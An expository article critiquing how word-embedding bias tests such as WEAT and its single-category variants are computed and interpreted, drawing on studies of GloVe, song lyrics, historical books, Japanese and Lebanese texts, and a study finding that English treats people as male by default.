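Mathematics words have an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with male terms and 0.09 with female terms, and arts words average 0.23 and 0.24. The male-minus-female gaps are +0.01 and −0.01, so the WEAT numerator is about 0.02. Because the published averages are rounded, each gap could be anywhere from near zero to 0.02 in size. The resulting effect size is 1.05, which is conventionally called "large".

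The effect size is large because the WEAT divides by the standard deviation of the association differences, which is only about 0.02. The individual cosines vary more, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.09, but averaging and subtracting them removes much of that variation, including any general closeness of a word to both lists. Dividing the difference of 0.02 by 0.02 gives an effect size of about 1. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the individual cosines would give about 0.25.

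Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's objection to averaging has some force here. The effect size of 1.05 means that the mathematics words and the arts words are fairly well separated, but the differences in similarity are all tiny. The 2017 p-value of .018 is evidence that this separation is not just chance. Whether a difference of 0.02 has any practical effect depends on how software uses the vectors.

The Level 3 cosines are also hard to interpret on their own. Wolfe and colleagues treat a positive cosine as similarity and a negative one as dissimilarity, but Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) found in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* that 2,000 randomly chosen vectors from a smaller GloVe model had an average pairwise cosine of 0.192. In that model, a cosine of 0.10 would be below average for two randomly chosen words. This average may differ in the larger model that Wolfe and colleagues used, but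 a sample of random pairs from that model would help readers interpret the Level 3 averages.

### How much the labels depend on significance

The significant score of 0.60 mentioned earlier is for flowers, which were tested with 25 attribute words on each side. The non-significant 0.63 is for African American names, which were tested with eight on each side. Wolfe and colleagues mark significance with asterisks at Level 2 but don't report p-values. A t-test approximation from the published scores and the number of attribute words gives estimated one-tailed p-values of about .02 for flowers and .11 for African American names.

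List length also helps explain why only the flowers and insects test and the instruments and weapons test produced a divergent pattern. With the same scores but only eight attribute words on each side, the first would have been non-directional and the second AX-singular. Six of the eight social tests have only seven or eight words on each side, so they were much less likely to show two significant leanings. The other two, both on race, have 25 words on each side but still show no significant leanings, though the score of 0.46 for European American names in the first falls just short of significance.

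The score for the European American names has almost the same estimated p-value as the score of 0.83 for science. Both p-values are roughly .05 in a one-tailed test, but the one for science is just below .05 and the one for the names is just above it, so science and arts count as AX-singular while the first test of race counts as non-directional.

A two-tailed test is the better choice here. Its estimated p-value is about .10 for science and, as before, .06 for old names. Neither would be significant, so science and arts would become non-directional, and young and old names would become AX-singular. The only uniform pattern among the ten tests therefore depends on using a one-tailed test.

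#### One significant score and one non-significant score

Four of the ten tests are singular, but this doesn't show that the two target sets in each of them differ. *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, an article on teaching statistics, illustrates why with a made-up example of two drugs tested on mice. Drug A improves performance by 25 seconds with a standard error of 10, which is significant, and drug B improves it by 10 seconds with the same standard error, which is not. The difference between the drugs is 15 seconds, but its standard error is about 14 because both estimates are uncertain. The experiment therefore provides hardly any evidence that drug A is better.

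The problem also affects results further from the threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that p-values of .2 and .005 from two identical experiments are compatible with the same underlying effect. The two results are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the gap of 1.5 is only about one standard error of the difference between them.

In their appendix, Wolfe and colleagues repeated the ten tests on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. In the test of old and young names, the gap between the average cosines was about 0.03 for both sets, and the WEAT effect size was −0.09. But old names scored 1.07, which was significant, and young names scored 0.56, which was not. The result is therefore labelled AY-singular, which suggests that only old names are associated with pleasantness. The scores differ mainly because the cosines of the young names were more scattered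 across the attribute words.

The significant WEAT result establishes that the target sets in the four singular tests differ in the GloVe vectors, which the labels alone could not establish.

Reading "non-directional" as "neutral" would repeat the mistake discussed earlier, which *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* examines in published articles. Wolfe and colleagues come close to making it when they write that African American names are associated with "neither Pleasantness nor Unpleasantness", since the test with the short lists only failed to detect an association.

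### The same tests on Google News

The appendix also reports results for the Google News vectors, where seven of the ten tests have a different label than in the GloVe vectors. The flower/insect and instrument/weapon tests are no longer divergent. The career/family test becomes divergent, with scores of 1.52 for male names and −1.37 for female names, both significant. The finding that no social test is divergent therefore applies only to the GloVe vectors.

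The signs of the scores change less between the two embeddings than the labels do. Of the 20 target-set scores, 18 have the same sign in both embeddings. The exceptions are mathematics (0.38 to −0.48) and science (0.83 to −0.09).

Science and arts show most clearly what a WEAT effect size can hide:

| Vectors | WEAT effect size | Science | Arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.23 | 0.83* | −0.05 |
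| Google News | 1.24 | −0.09 | −1.36* |

The WEAT effect sizes for GloVe and Google News are practically the same. But in GloVe, science words lean male and arts words are neutral, while in Google News, science words are neutral and arts words lean female. The effect size alone can't show whether the stereotype is about science or about the arts.

There are two possible explanations. The web text behind GloVe may portray science as male and the news text may portray the arts as female, or the zero point may differ between the two embeddings. Compared with GloVe, Google News shifted the gap between male and female terms toward female by about 0.04 for science and 0.05 for arts. A constant offset of that size would produce the whole change without any difference in stereotypes. Scoring a set of control words in both embeddings would show which explanation is more likely.

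### What the WEAT still does better

If the offset explanation is correct, the WEAT gives the right answer here and the single-category scores are misleading. The WEAT also directly tests whether two target sets differ. In three of the GloVe tests, the difference between the sets was significant even though neither set's score was. Wolfe and colleagues count this sensitivity to small differences as an advantage of the WEAT, and note that its results often agree with tests on people.

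For some kinds of discrimination, the comparison is also more relevant. The 16 European American and 16 African American names come from an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements and varied only the names. Caliskan and colleagues report that the applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. An employer who likes both groups but prefers one still discriminates against the other. Similarly, if software ranked these applicants by how close their names were to pleasant words relative to unpleasant ones, adding the same amount to every name's association difference would not change the ranking. The software could therefore discriminate against one group even if both groups' names leaned towards pleasantness.

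The WEAT cancels an offset only if it is the same for all target words. Ono and colleagues tested how much the WEAT's results depend on the overall shape of an embedding. They subtracted the average vector from every word's vector and then rescaled the space so that the vectors varied equally in all directions, a procedure called whitening. Of the ten WEATs, only the first test of race lost significance in the smaller GloVe model, where its effect size fell from 0.95 to 0.24. In the Google News vectors, three tests lost significance, including both that compare the arts with mathematics or science.

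Whitening doesn't necessarily give a more accurate result. In GloVe, it brought cosines closer to people's ratings of how related two words are, raising the correlation on one standard list from 0.477 to 0.586. In the Google News vectors, it lowered the correlation on the same list slightly, from 0.686 to 0.661. The disappearance of the race result in GloVe is therefore better evidence of a distortion than the disappearance of the gender results in Google News. Whitening starts by subtracting the average vector, so it could also remove part of the offset in single-category scores, but Ono and colleagues applied it only to the WEAT.

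## Gender in song lyrics by male and female artists

The ten original tests used vectors trained on web pages and news. Betti, Abrate and Kaltenbrunner (2023), in *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics*, ran similar tests on pop songs and reported each WEAT effect size with the two single-category scores. In nine of their 24 rows of results, both target sets lean toward the same attribute set.

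### Five training runs that had to agree

The researchers had 171,324 songs by male solo artists and 72,822 by female solo artists. They trained word2vec vectors from scratch on the men's lyrics, on the women's lyrics and on the two together, and ran eight tests on each set of vectors. Two tests, one on flowers and insects and one on instruments and weapons, checked whether the vectors had learned ordinary associations. The other six concerned gender. Most of the word lists came from earlier studies. The researchers dropped any word that occurred fewer than five times in one of the three collections, then trimmed the longer list in each pair until both were the same length. For first names, they used the most frequent ones in the lyrics.

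The researchers added the single-category score because the WEAT combines the associations of both target sets into one effect size, which doesn't show each set's association on its own.

Because word2vec starts from random numbers, Betti et al. trained each set of vectors five times. They reported the score from the first run and called it significant only if all five runs were significant at the same level. This is a useful safeguard because George and colleagues' results varied considerably between trainings.

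However, the five runs use the same songs and word lists, so their agreement doesn't show whether the results would hold with different ones. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) tests the effect of word choice by resampling both the topic words and the gender words with replacement and recalculating the association each time. The five-run rule is also probably harder to pass in the women's lyrics. There are fewer than half as many songs, so the vectors should be noisier, and a result counts as non-significant if even one run misses significance by chance.

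These rows best show how the two measures differ. One asterisk means p < .10 in all five runs, and two mean p < .05.

| Lyrics | Targets (X / Y) | Attributes (A / B) | WEAT effect size | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Strength / weakness | Male / female terms | 1.16** | 1.71** | 0.40 |
| All | Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 2.97** | 0.41 | −2.79** |
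| Women's | Mathematics and science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.29* | 0.06 | −1.26** |
| Men's | Male / female names | Career / family | 0.84** | −0.24 | −1.04** |
| Men's | Career / family | Male / female names | 2.56** | 2.76** | −0.60 |

### Scores above 2

Betti et al. noticed that published implementations of the WEAT differ in which standard deviation they use, and chose the within-group version because it matches Cohen's d. Other public code, such as Fair Embedding Engine's *Source code for fee.metrics.weat*, uses the total standard deviation, which can't produce an effect size as large as 2.97. With that divisor, 2.97 would become about 1.7 and 1.16 would become about 1.0, so the lyrics results aren't directly comparable with the 2017 results.

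Some of the single-category scores also exceed 2, which the 2017 formula with the total standard deviation doesn't allow when the attribute lists are equally long. The likely explanation is that the scores come from a different formula, which a follow-up study, *Tuning Into Bias* (Chen, Satish and colleagues, 2024), attributes to Betti and his co-authors. Like Charlesworth and colleagues' score, it divides by the spread across the target words, so it has no upper limit. The published numbers fit this formula, since in each of the 24 rows some ratio between the spreads of X and Y reproduces the WEAT effect size from the two single scores. The ratio also lets us compare the undivided leans of X and Y, which the article doesn't print.

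The article describes the significance test for the single scores only as "analogous" to the WEAT's, which is unclear because the WEAT's test shuffles words between two target sets and here there is only one. Presumably the researchers shuffled the attribute words, which here are the gender terms. If so, a score is high when the target words lean toward one gender by similar amounts, but its significance depends on how much the cosines vary between "he", "man", "brother" and the other gender terms. This could explain why career words in the men's lyrics scored 1.91 with male and female nouns and pronouns without reaching significance, while strength words scored 1.24 with the same terms and did reach it. The career score could also lack asterisks because a single run out of five failed the test.

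The WEAT test was one-tailed. Some negative single-category scores also have asterisks, so the test for these scores must have been able to detect leans in both directions. If the researchers chose the tail after seeing the sign, one asterisk could mean a two-tailed p-value as high as .20.

### Strength without weakness, weapons without instruments

Betti et al. interpret a positive WEAT effect size to mean that the words in X are more similar to A than to B, and the words in Y are more similar to B than to A. All 24 rows of their results have positive effect sizes, but nine don't fit this pattern. X and Y lean significantly in opposite directions in only four rows. All four belong to the tests of flowers and instruments, so none of the 18 gender rows meets this standard.

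Strength words lean clearly male, at 1.71, and weakness words also lean male, at 0.40, though not significantly. The same is true of the men's lyrics and the women's lyrics taken separately. The effect size of 1.16 for strength and weakness would usually be read to mean that songs link strength with men and weakness with women, but the weakness score doesn't support the second link. The article does state that male artists associate weakness words with female terms, but that sentence is about the test of intelligence and appearance, so "weakness" is probably a slip for "appearance".

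The 0.40 score for weakness may not reflect a real male association, since there were no control words. The nearest substitute is the set of eight topics that the researchers scored against male and female nouns and pronouns. Four are stereotypically male and four stereotypically female, yet six of the eight lean male in the combined lyrics, including family words at 0.15. A mild male lean may therefore be typical of these vectors, in which case weakness would be close to neutral.

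The follow-up study also leaves it unclear which gender weakness words are associated with. Chen and colleagues took their target lists from the earlier researchers and trained separate vectors for each genre in a different collection of 537,553 songs, without dividing the songs by the artist's gender. Strength words leaned male in every genre, as before. Weakness words, which had previously leaned male, leaned female in several genres. The weakness list includes "loser", "failure" and "surrender" alongside "shy" and "fragile", and there is no obvious reason why songwriters should connect all of these with the same gender.

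The appearance words scored −0.13 in all the lyrics, and their score was not significant in any of the three collections. Male and female leanings may have cancelled each other out, since the list includes "handsome", "bald" and "muscular" as well as "pretty", "gorgeous" and "voluptuous".

The test of instruments and weapons has the largest effect size, 2.97. With the ratio of spreads that fits this row, weapons account for about 85 per cent of the gap between the two sets. Someone who saw only the effect size might conclude that singers are fond of instruments, but the evidence for that is a small, non-significant association.

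In the women's lyrics, arts words lean female (−1.26), and words for mathematics and science are almost exactly neutral (0.06), much as they were in the Google News vectors. The WEAT result of 1.29 therefore reflects the female lean of the arts words. It does not support the idea that women's songs associate science with men, unless the zero point is misplaced. That is possible here too, since five of the eight topics lean female.

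### Names as targets, topics as targets

The researchers ran the career and family test in both directions, a rare published example of swapping targets and attributes. The results for the men's lyrics look contradictory at first. With names as targets, male names are associated slightly more with family than with career (−0.24), and female names much more (−1.04). With topics as targets, career words are associated much more with male names than with female names (2.76), while family words are associated more with female names (−0.60).

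All four results can come from one table of average cosines. The WEAT numerator is the same in both directions, and together with the ratios of spreads it fixes the relative sizes of the four leans. The cosines below have these proportions, though their overall level and scale are invented:

| | Career words | Family words | Career minus family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
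| Female names | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Male minus female | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

The right-hand column shows that men's names in these lyrics are a little closer to family words than to career words, and women's names are much closer to family words. The bottom row shows that career words are closer to men's names than to women's. Both results can hold because a male name can be closer to family words than to career words and still be closer to career words than a female name is.

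Betti et al. notice this and report both results correctly in the body of the article, but their summary is less precise. They write that male artists' songs present men as "focused on career". That is a claim about men, so testing it requires names as the targets, and the score for male names points away from career, if anything. The men's lyrics do support the claim that career words are more strongly associated with male names than with female names.

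The same confusion affects the paper's conclusion that in women's songs, female terms are closer to art than to mathematics and science. The score of −1.26 compares how closely female and male terms are associated with a list of arts words. To find out whether "she" is closer to "poetry" than to "algebra", the researchers would have had to make the gender terms the targets, and they ran that swapped version only for career and family.

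A different offset can distort the scores in each direction. If songs mention people of any kind more often in connection with families than with offices, the whole family column rises. Both sets of names then move towards family, but the bottom row doesn't change. If male names are closer to words of every kind, perhaps because of how frequent they are, the whole top row rises. Career and family words then both move towards men, but the right-hand column doesn't change. So a researcher who suspects an offset between career and family words can put more trust in the scores with topics as targets, and one who suspects an offset between male and female names can put more trust in the scores with names as targets.

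The swap also raised the WEAT effect size from 0.84 to 2.56, entirely because the divisor changed. The association differences vary about three times as much across names as across topic words. Both effect sizes describe the same +0.10, although the second looks like a far stronger stereotype.

### Men's lyrics against women's

The researchers compared the two groups of artists directly using the Sliced Word Embedding Association Test (SWEAT), which Bianchi, Nicoli and colleagues (2021) introduced in *SWEAT*. The test measures how much more strongly each word in a target set is associated with one attribute set than with another, in two collections of text. The score is the sum of these differences in the first collection minus the sum in the second. The significance test works like the WEAT's, with the two collections in place of the two target sets. In a trial on Reddit posts, words about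 parenting were more negative in a forum for people without children than in one about babies (effect size −1.29, p = .0079), while words about money didn't differ significantly between the two.

SWEAT is also a difference between two leans, so it can hide a lean that both collections share. Bianchi and colleagues therefore speak of polarization only when the associations in the two collections have opposite signs. In Betti et al., musical instruments have positive single-category scores in both men's lyrics (0.23) and women's (0.61), so they are closer to pleasant words in both. Yet Betti et al. take the SWEAT score of −0.24 to mean that instruments are closer to unpleasant words in men's lyrics and to pleasant words in women's. The negative score reflects only a weaker association with pleasant words in men's lyrics.

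The results for names need a similar correction. SWEAT was −0.92 for female names and −0.68 for male names, so men's lyrics place both sets of names closer to family, relative to career, than women's lyrics do. If the two lists of names are equally long, about three-quarters of the shift in female names also occurs in male names. Men may sing about everybody in more domestic terms, or the zero point may differ between the two sets of vectors. Only the remaining −0.24 is specific to women's names, and the article has no significance test for it.

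The two sets of vectors could have different zero points because the researchers trained them separately. Bianchi and colleagues advise aligning the sets first and keeping only attribute words whose meaning is stable across both. Rotating one set to match the other wouldn't help by itself, since rotation leaves every cosine within that set unchanged. The choice of attribute words could matter more. In love songs, "he" and "she" may well play different parts depending on who is singing, in which case the gender terms would mean something different in the two collections.

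Betti et al. describe the women's lyrics as closer to gender neutrality than the men's, except in the arts. Part of their case rests on results that did not reach significance in the smaller collection, which is weak evidence. The arts exception is also uncertain, because SWEAT found no significant difference between the scores for arts words in the women's lyrics (−1.26) and the men's (−0.09). It is therefore too early to say that only women's songs have this bias.

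The evidence on strength is better. Strength words lean male in both collections, at 1.24 for male artists and 0.70 for female artists, and here the direct comparison was significant (SWEAT 0.32, p < .05). In *Quantifying cultural change*, Boghrati and Berger analyzed a quarter of a million songs from the past 50 years and found a similar pattern for competence, a related trait. Songs were less likely to associate competence with women than with men, though the gap had narrowed. Male artists accounted for the change, because female artists had been less biased from the start.

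## Mathematics, arts and gender across two centuries of books

Betti et al. compared two sets of vectors, one for each gender of singer. A study of change over time needs a set for each period, and a measure can change from one set to the next for technical reasons. In vectors trained on books published since 1810, the WEAT effect size for mathematics and arts suggests that a gender stereotype had disappeared by about 1960 and returned in the 1990s. The separate scores for mathematics and arts show a different pattern.

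### One set of vectors per decade

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained word2vec separately on English books from each decade between 1800 and 1999. The vectors are part of HistWords, a public collection that also covers French, German and Chinese. The English text comes from Google Books and contains about 850 billion words. Each vector has 300 numbers and reflects the four words on either side of every occurrence of its word. Words that occur fewer than 500 times in a decade have no usable vector for that decade.

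Training for each decade started from the previous decade's vectors. Training adjusts a frequent word's vector more often, so a rare word's vector may stay closer to its position in the previous decade. Hamilton and his co-authors tested the method on word pairs whose history is known. For example, "gay" moved away from "happy" and towards "lesbian". In the full English collection, every pair they could test moved in the right direction. But these are large changes of meaning, while a gender association can depend on a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two cosines.

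### A stereotype that seems to return

Wolfe and colleagues applied the ML-EAT to these vectors, with eight words each for mathematics, arts, men and women. They left out the first decade because many of the words had no vector in it. They also replaced three words from the 2017 lists that had no vector in several later decades: "math" became "mathematics", "calculus" became "calculation" and "symphony" became "music".

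The WEAT effect size fell to its lowest value, 0.07, around 1960. By the 1990s it was 1.25, a level last seen in the 1920s. The set-level scores show which side was responsible:

| Decades | Mathematics | Arts | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810s–1890s | Not significant | Significantly female | BY-singular |
| 1900s | Significantly male | Significantly female | AB-divergent |
| 1910s–1930s | Not significant | Significantly female | BY-singular |
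| 1940s–1990s | Not significant | Not significant | Non-directional |

For most of the period, the stereotype was about the arts rather than mathematics. Mathematics leaned significantly male in only one decade of 19, which could easily be chance. Even if mathematics had no lean, 19 independent tests at the .05 level would produce at least one significant result 62 per cent of the time.

In the 1990s, mathematics scored 0.38 and arts −0.18. Neither score is significant, so Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the underlying pattern had not changed, even though the WEAT effect size had risen sharply. The mathematics score happens to match the GloVe score, and in GloVe too the WEAT effect size was large and neither score was significant.

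### How 0.38 and −0.18 become 1.25

Suppose the spread across the gender words, the divisor in each single-category score, was 0.05 for both target sets (an invented figure). The gap would then be 0.38 × 0.05 = 0.019 for mathematics and −0.009 for arts, making the WEAT numerator 0.028. An effect size of 1.25 would then require a spread of about 0.022 in the association differences across the 16 target words.

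The invented figure doesn't affect the ratio. As long as the two sets had the same spread across the gender words, that spread must have been about 2.2 times the spread across the target words. This is plausible because some differences between gender words affect the two spreads unequally. If "hers" is further from nearly every word in the language than "woman" is, that increases the spread across the gender words and lowers both single-category scores. But it shifts the association difference of every target word by a similar amount, so it adds little to the WEAT's divisor.

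Two different decades can therefore have the same effect size. In one, mathematics might average −0.01 and arts −0.09, with a spread of 0.064 across the target words. In the other, mathematics might average +0.02 and arts −0.01, with a spread of 0.024. The effect size is 1.25 in both, though the gap between the two subjects is 0.08 in the first and 0.03 in the second. The return to the 1920s level may be an example of this, because arts leaned significantly female in the 1920s but not in the 1990s.

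The rise since 1960 is harder to dismiss. The effect size went from 0.07 to 1.25, and the spread would have had to shrink by a factor of 18 to produce that rise without any change in the numerator. The gender associations of mathematics and arts must therefore have moved apart. A t-test approximation for the 1990s gives a two-tailed p-value of about .007. But 0.07 is the lowest of 19 values, so starting the comparison there exaggerates the rise.

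The separate scores also don't prove that the arts had become neutral. With eight gender words on each side, a score has a standard error of about 0.5, so a score of −0.18 is compatible with anything from about −1.2 to 0.8. The long run of significant results up to the 1930s, followed by six decades without one, is better evidence of a decline than any single decade. But the decades aren't independent, because they share word lists and each set of vectors was built from the previous one.

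### Career, family, science and arts

Jones, Amin and colleagues (2020), in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, had already used HistWords to measure four subjects separately. Their article, in the journal *Sociological Science*, defines the male bias of a set of words T as

male bias = mean of cos(t, m) over all pairs of t in T and male term m − mean of cos(t, f) over all pairs of t in T and female term f

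This is the numerator of the set-level single-category score, and a positive value means that the subject is closer to the male terms. The researchers calculated it for 20 decades, from the 1800s to the 1990s, and fitted a straight line to each subject:

| Subject | Side | Change in male bias per decade | Change over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | Male | −0.0016 | −0.031 |
| Science | Male | −0.0008 | −0.015 |
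| Family | Female | +0.0015 | +0.028 |
| Arts | Female | +0.0017 | +0.032 |

All four lines move towards zero without reaching it. The trend for science is the weakest and is not significant after a Bonferroni correction. The average size of the bias across the four subjects fell from 0.054 to 0.019.

A drifting zero point can't explain this result because it would shift all four subjects in the same direction. Instead, two became less male and two became less female. The four trends average only +0.0002 per decade, so there was hardly any common drift.

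However, a change of scale could explain it. If writers came to use the male and female terms more alike, the average vectors of those terms would move closer together, and the male bias of almost every word would shrink. Jones and colleagues do describe the trends as a convergence between the concepts of male and female. That would be a real change in the language, but a single change in the gender words rather than four separate changes in how people wrote about careers, science, families and the arts. Comparing the spread of male bias across the whole vocabulary in each decade would help to distinguish these two explanations.

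#### Which gender moved

Male bias can fall because a subject moves away from men or because it moves towards women, so Jones and colleagues also fitted separate lines to the average cosines with male and female terms. Family words moved closer to male terms, by 0.0021 per decade, and career words moved closer to female terms, by 0.0016. The two traditional pairings, women with family (+0.0006) and men with career (−0.0001), showed no significant change. The researchers conclude that both genders took on new associations but kept the old ones. They relate this to the "second shift", the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for the housework that women do after a day of paid work.

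This conclusion depends on treating zero change in a cosine as the baseline. On average, the four cosines rose by about 0.001 per decade. If cosines between all sorts of words rose by that much, perhaps because the collection of books grew, we should subtract it. The cosine between women and family would then fall by 0.0004 per decade and the one between men and career by 0.0011, so the traditional pairings would have weakened after all. Subtracting the same amount from every cosine doesn't change the difference between male and female terms, so the male-bias trends are more reliable than the trends for each gender. The evidence of no change is also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for women and family runs from −0.0007 to 0.0019 per decade, and a rise at the upper end would add up to more than the entire estimated change in the male bias of family words.

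#### Where the two analyses meet

Both analyses use the same eight pairs of gender words, and their arts lists share six of eight words. In both, the arts leaned female and the lean weakened over time. Jones and colleagues stress that a bias remains, while the ML-EAT classifies the arts as non-directional from the 1940s on. A small female lean in the 1990s is consistent with both, because Jones and colleagues test for a trend across 20 decades and the ML-EAT tests whether each decade's score differs from zero.

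The trends for science and the arts are in tension with the WEAT result. Science lost male bias and the arts lost female bias, so the undivided gap between them narrowed by about 0.0025 per decade. That looks like a steady decline, with no sign of the bias returning in the 1990s. But the trend is for science, not mathematics, and a straight line through 20 points can hide a rise in the last two or three. Settling this would require the undivided gap between mathematics and the arts for each decade.

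### What else changed in two hundred years

The word lists came from modern psychology, and some of their words don't suit old books. The science list of Jones and colleagues includes "NASA", an agency founded in 1958, and "Einstein". Their arts list includes "symphony", one of the words that Wolfe and colleagues had to replace. The average for science in 1850 therefore can't use all the same words as the average for 1990. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) found that "CEO" was missing even from its sample of books from the 1950s. It also found that gender associations in GloVe vectors varied with the number of neighbouring words counted as context.

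Other words stayed in use but began to appear in different contexts. Hamilton and colleagues list "male" among the words that shifted most in fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. They note that its meaning is the same, but its use in discussions of gender equality is fairly new. "Male" is one of only eight male terms in both analyses, so this shift can affect every subject's score.

The mix of books matters even more for a test of mathematics. When Hamilton and colleagues searched the full English collection for the words that had changed most, scientific terms dominated the list because the sample of books had changed, so they switched to fiction. A growing share of technical books could move "algebra" and "geometry" away from both male and female words, and move "novel" towards its scientific use, as in "a novel method". Neither change would involve a stereotype. A simple check would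 be to repeat both analyses on the HistWords fiction vectors, although fiction may contain too little mathematics.

The HistWords results may also depend on the shape of the embedding space. Ono and colleagues found that whitening changed the significance of over 30 per cent of 70 WEAT results from seven models. They did not test HistWords, but in the Google News vectors, which were also made with word2vec, the mathematics and arts result was no longer significant after whitening.

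Even a real shift in association can have several causes. Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased author would also link women with science more often once more women had become scientists. In a thesis on American literature, Zhu (2025) finds that words for a lack of intelligence moved towards the male side during the twentieth century. Zhu suggests that the tone of the writing may have become harsher, which would bring these words closer to men even if writers had not come to see men as less intelligent.

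### Newspapers in Lebanon and books in Japan

Historical studies still differ in whether they report the two sides separately. Mourad, Abu Salem and Elbassuoni (2025), in *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings*, trained vectors for each year of two Lebanese newspaper archives, one going back to the 1930s. They used the WEAT to compare mathematics with arts and science with arts. They describe finding significant associations between men and science and between women and arts, but one WEAT effect size can't establish both. In the HistWords vectors, the same description would have been right for mathematics and arts in only one decade.

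*Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* reports each subject on its own, as Jones and colleagues did. It uses undivided association differences, with positive values for a female lean, in vectors for each year from 1900 to 1998. Its lists are much longer, with 85 words for home, 551 for work, 35 for politics and 20 pairs of gender words. The trends, in ten-thousandths per year, are:

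| Subject | 1900–1944 | 1946–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| Work | −1.7* | +1.6* |
| Politics | −2.7* | +2.3* |

The asterisks mark significant trends. Home words leaned slightly female throughout, while work and politics words leaned male for most of the century. The paper concludes that home stayed stable, while the trends for work and politics changed direction around 1945, when the Allied occupation introduced votes for women and equal rights at work. A WEAT of politics against home would have shown the gap widening and then narrowing, but not that the change came mostly from politics.

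Unlike the four subjects in English books, all three Japanese subjects moved in the same direction, first down and then up. A drifting zero point would produce this same pattern. If we treat home as a rough control and subtract its change in trend, the change for work shrinks by about 40 per cent and the change for politics by about 27 per cent. The remaining changes still fit the paper's account, but the paper doesn't test whether work and politics changed significantly more than home did.

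The estimated share of men among writers of the Japanese books also fell, from 92 per cent in 1944 to 66 per cent in 1998, so part of the postwar trend may come from new writers and not from a change in how men wrote. The mix of genres looks steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.966 between one year and the next, but small yearly changes could still add up to a slow drift over fifty years.

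## Whether everyday English leans towards men

In the Japanese books, the trends for home, work and politics may have moved together only because the zero point drifted. Some researchers study this kind of shared lean itself, asking whether English words in general are closer to words for men than to words for women. A WEAT can't answer this, because any lean the two target sets share cancels out. Two studies from 2022 measured the lean directly and found it was male. Experiments on word frequency have since shown that a male lean can also appear in meaningless text.

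### Words for people

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested the old claim that people treat men as the default human beings and women as a departure from it. If the claim is right, words such as "individual", "somebody" and "humanity" should have vectors closer to words for men than to words for women.

The researchers used ready-made fastText vectors trained on more than 630 billion words of web pages from May 2017. They listed 36 words for men and 38 for women, including "he", "male", "she" and "female". They took each word for people, averaged its cosine similarities with the words in each list, and compared the two averages. They then did the same with words that describe what people are like and what they do.

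| Words compared with the gender words | Male lean (difference in average cosine) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words for people | 0.017 | 0.47 |
| 538 common personality traits | 0.013 | 0.29 |
| 178 traits from research on gender stereotypes | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| 252 entries for verbs that people do or undergo | 0.011 | 0.26 |

All four differences were significant (p < .001). Each is an ordinary association difference, averaged over a list. The effect size divides this difference by the standard deviation of the average cosines, which is about 0.04, so even the largest effect comes from a difference of less than 0.02.

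The result didn't depend on one embedding. In preregistered replications with GloVe vectors, the four effect sizes were 0.67, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.40. Vectors trained on medical research and clinical notes gave similar results. Because English speakers sometimes use "he" for a person of unknown gender, Bailey and colleagues also removed "he", "his", "man" and similar words, together with their female counterparts. The first effect size fell only from 0.47 to 0.43.

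The studies lack a list of control words unrelated to people. If "table" and "although" also lean male by 0.017, the first result isn't specific to the concept of a person. The studies also conflict with the finding by Charlesworth and colleagues that 76 per cent of their 170 traits leaned female. Both teams used fastText, but with different texts, traits and gender words. Each result may be true of its own texts, but neither is enough to generalise about how English describes people.

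### An asymmetry that the WEAT can't show

Bailey and colleagues also predicted that, if men are the default, words for men would be about equally close to all traits, while words for women would be closer to the traits people consider feminine. To test this, they looked at whether each trait was stereotypically male ("arrogant", "rational") or female ("gentle", "appreciative").

For the 178 traits, half of them male and half female, the published differences and rounded averages are enough to work out the four average cosines to within about 0.002:

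| | Male-stereotyped traits | Female-stereotyped traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for men | 0.146 | 0.144 | +0.002 |
| Words for women | 0.129 | 0.143 | −0.014 |
| Men minus women | +0.017 | +0.001 | +0.016 |

The right-hand column fits the prediction. Words for men are equally close to both kinds of trait (p = .807), and words for women are closer to the female-stereotyped ones (p = .049).

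This is why Bailey and colleagues preferred raw cosines to the WEAT. The WEAT numerator is the +0.016 in the corner, and it would be the same if the two rows had differences of +0.008 and −0.008. They still ran WEATs in their *Supplementary online materials* to check that their data reproduced the stereotypes found in earlier work. The effect sizes were 0.67 for the rated traits in the longer list, 0.57 for the 178 traits and 0.64 for the verbs, all with p < .001. Someone who saw only these numbers would probably picture two opposite stereotypes of similar strength.

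The supplement concludes that the stereotyping "was driven by stereotypes about women, not men". That holds when the gender words are the targets. When the traits are the targets, as in the bottom row, male-stereotyped traits are closer to words for men, while female-stereotyped traits are about equally close to words for men and women, so the male-stereotyped traits produce the WEAT result. Both descriptions reflect the same low cosine similarity between words for women and male-stereotyped traits.

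One significant and one non-significant result don't establish an asymmetry, as with the singular patterns in the ten original tests. If the stereotype were symmetrical, the two differences would add up to zero. They add up to −0.012, with a standard error of about 0.013 (estimated from the published standard errors), so a symmetrical stereotype remains possible. The same is true of the rated traits in the longer list.

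The verbs provide better evidence. Their differences were −0.008 for men and −0.022 for women, and the sum of −0.030 is about three standard errors from zero. In the GloVe replication, words for men and words for women were both significantly closer to the female verbs, such as "giggle" and "kiss", than to the male ones, such as "kill" and "appoint". The WEAT effect size of 0.73 does not show this one-directional pattern. But the female verbs may be closer to words for people in general. Bailey and colleagues could have checked this by comparing both sets of verbs with their 30 words for people.

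### A score for every word

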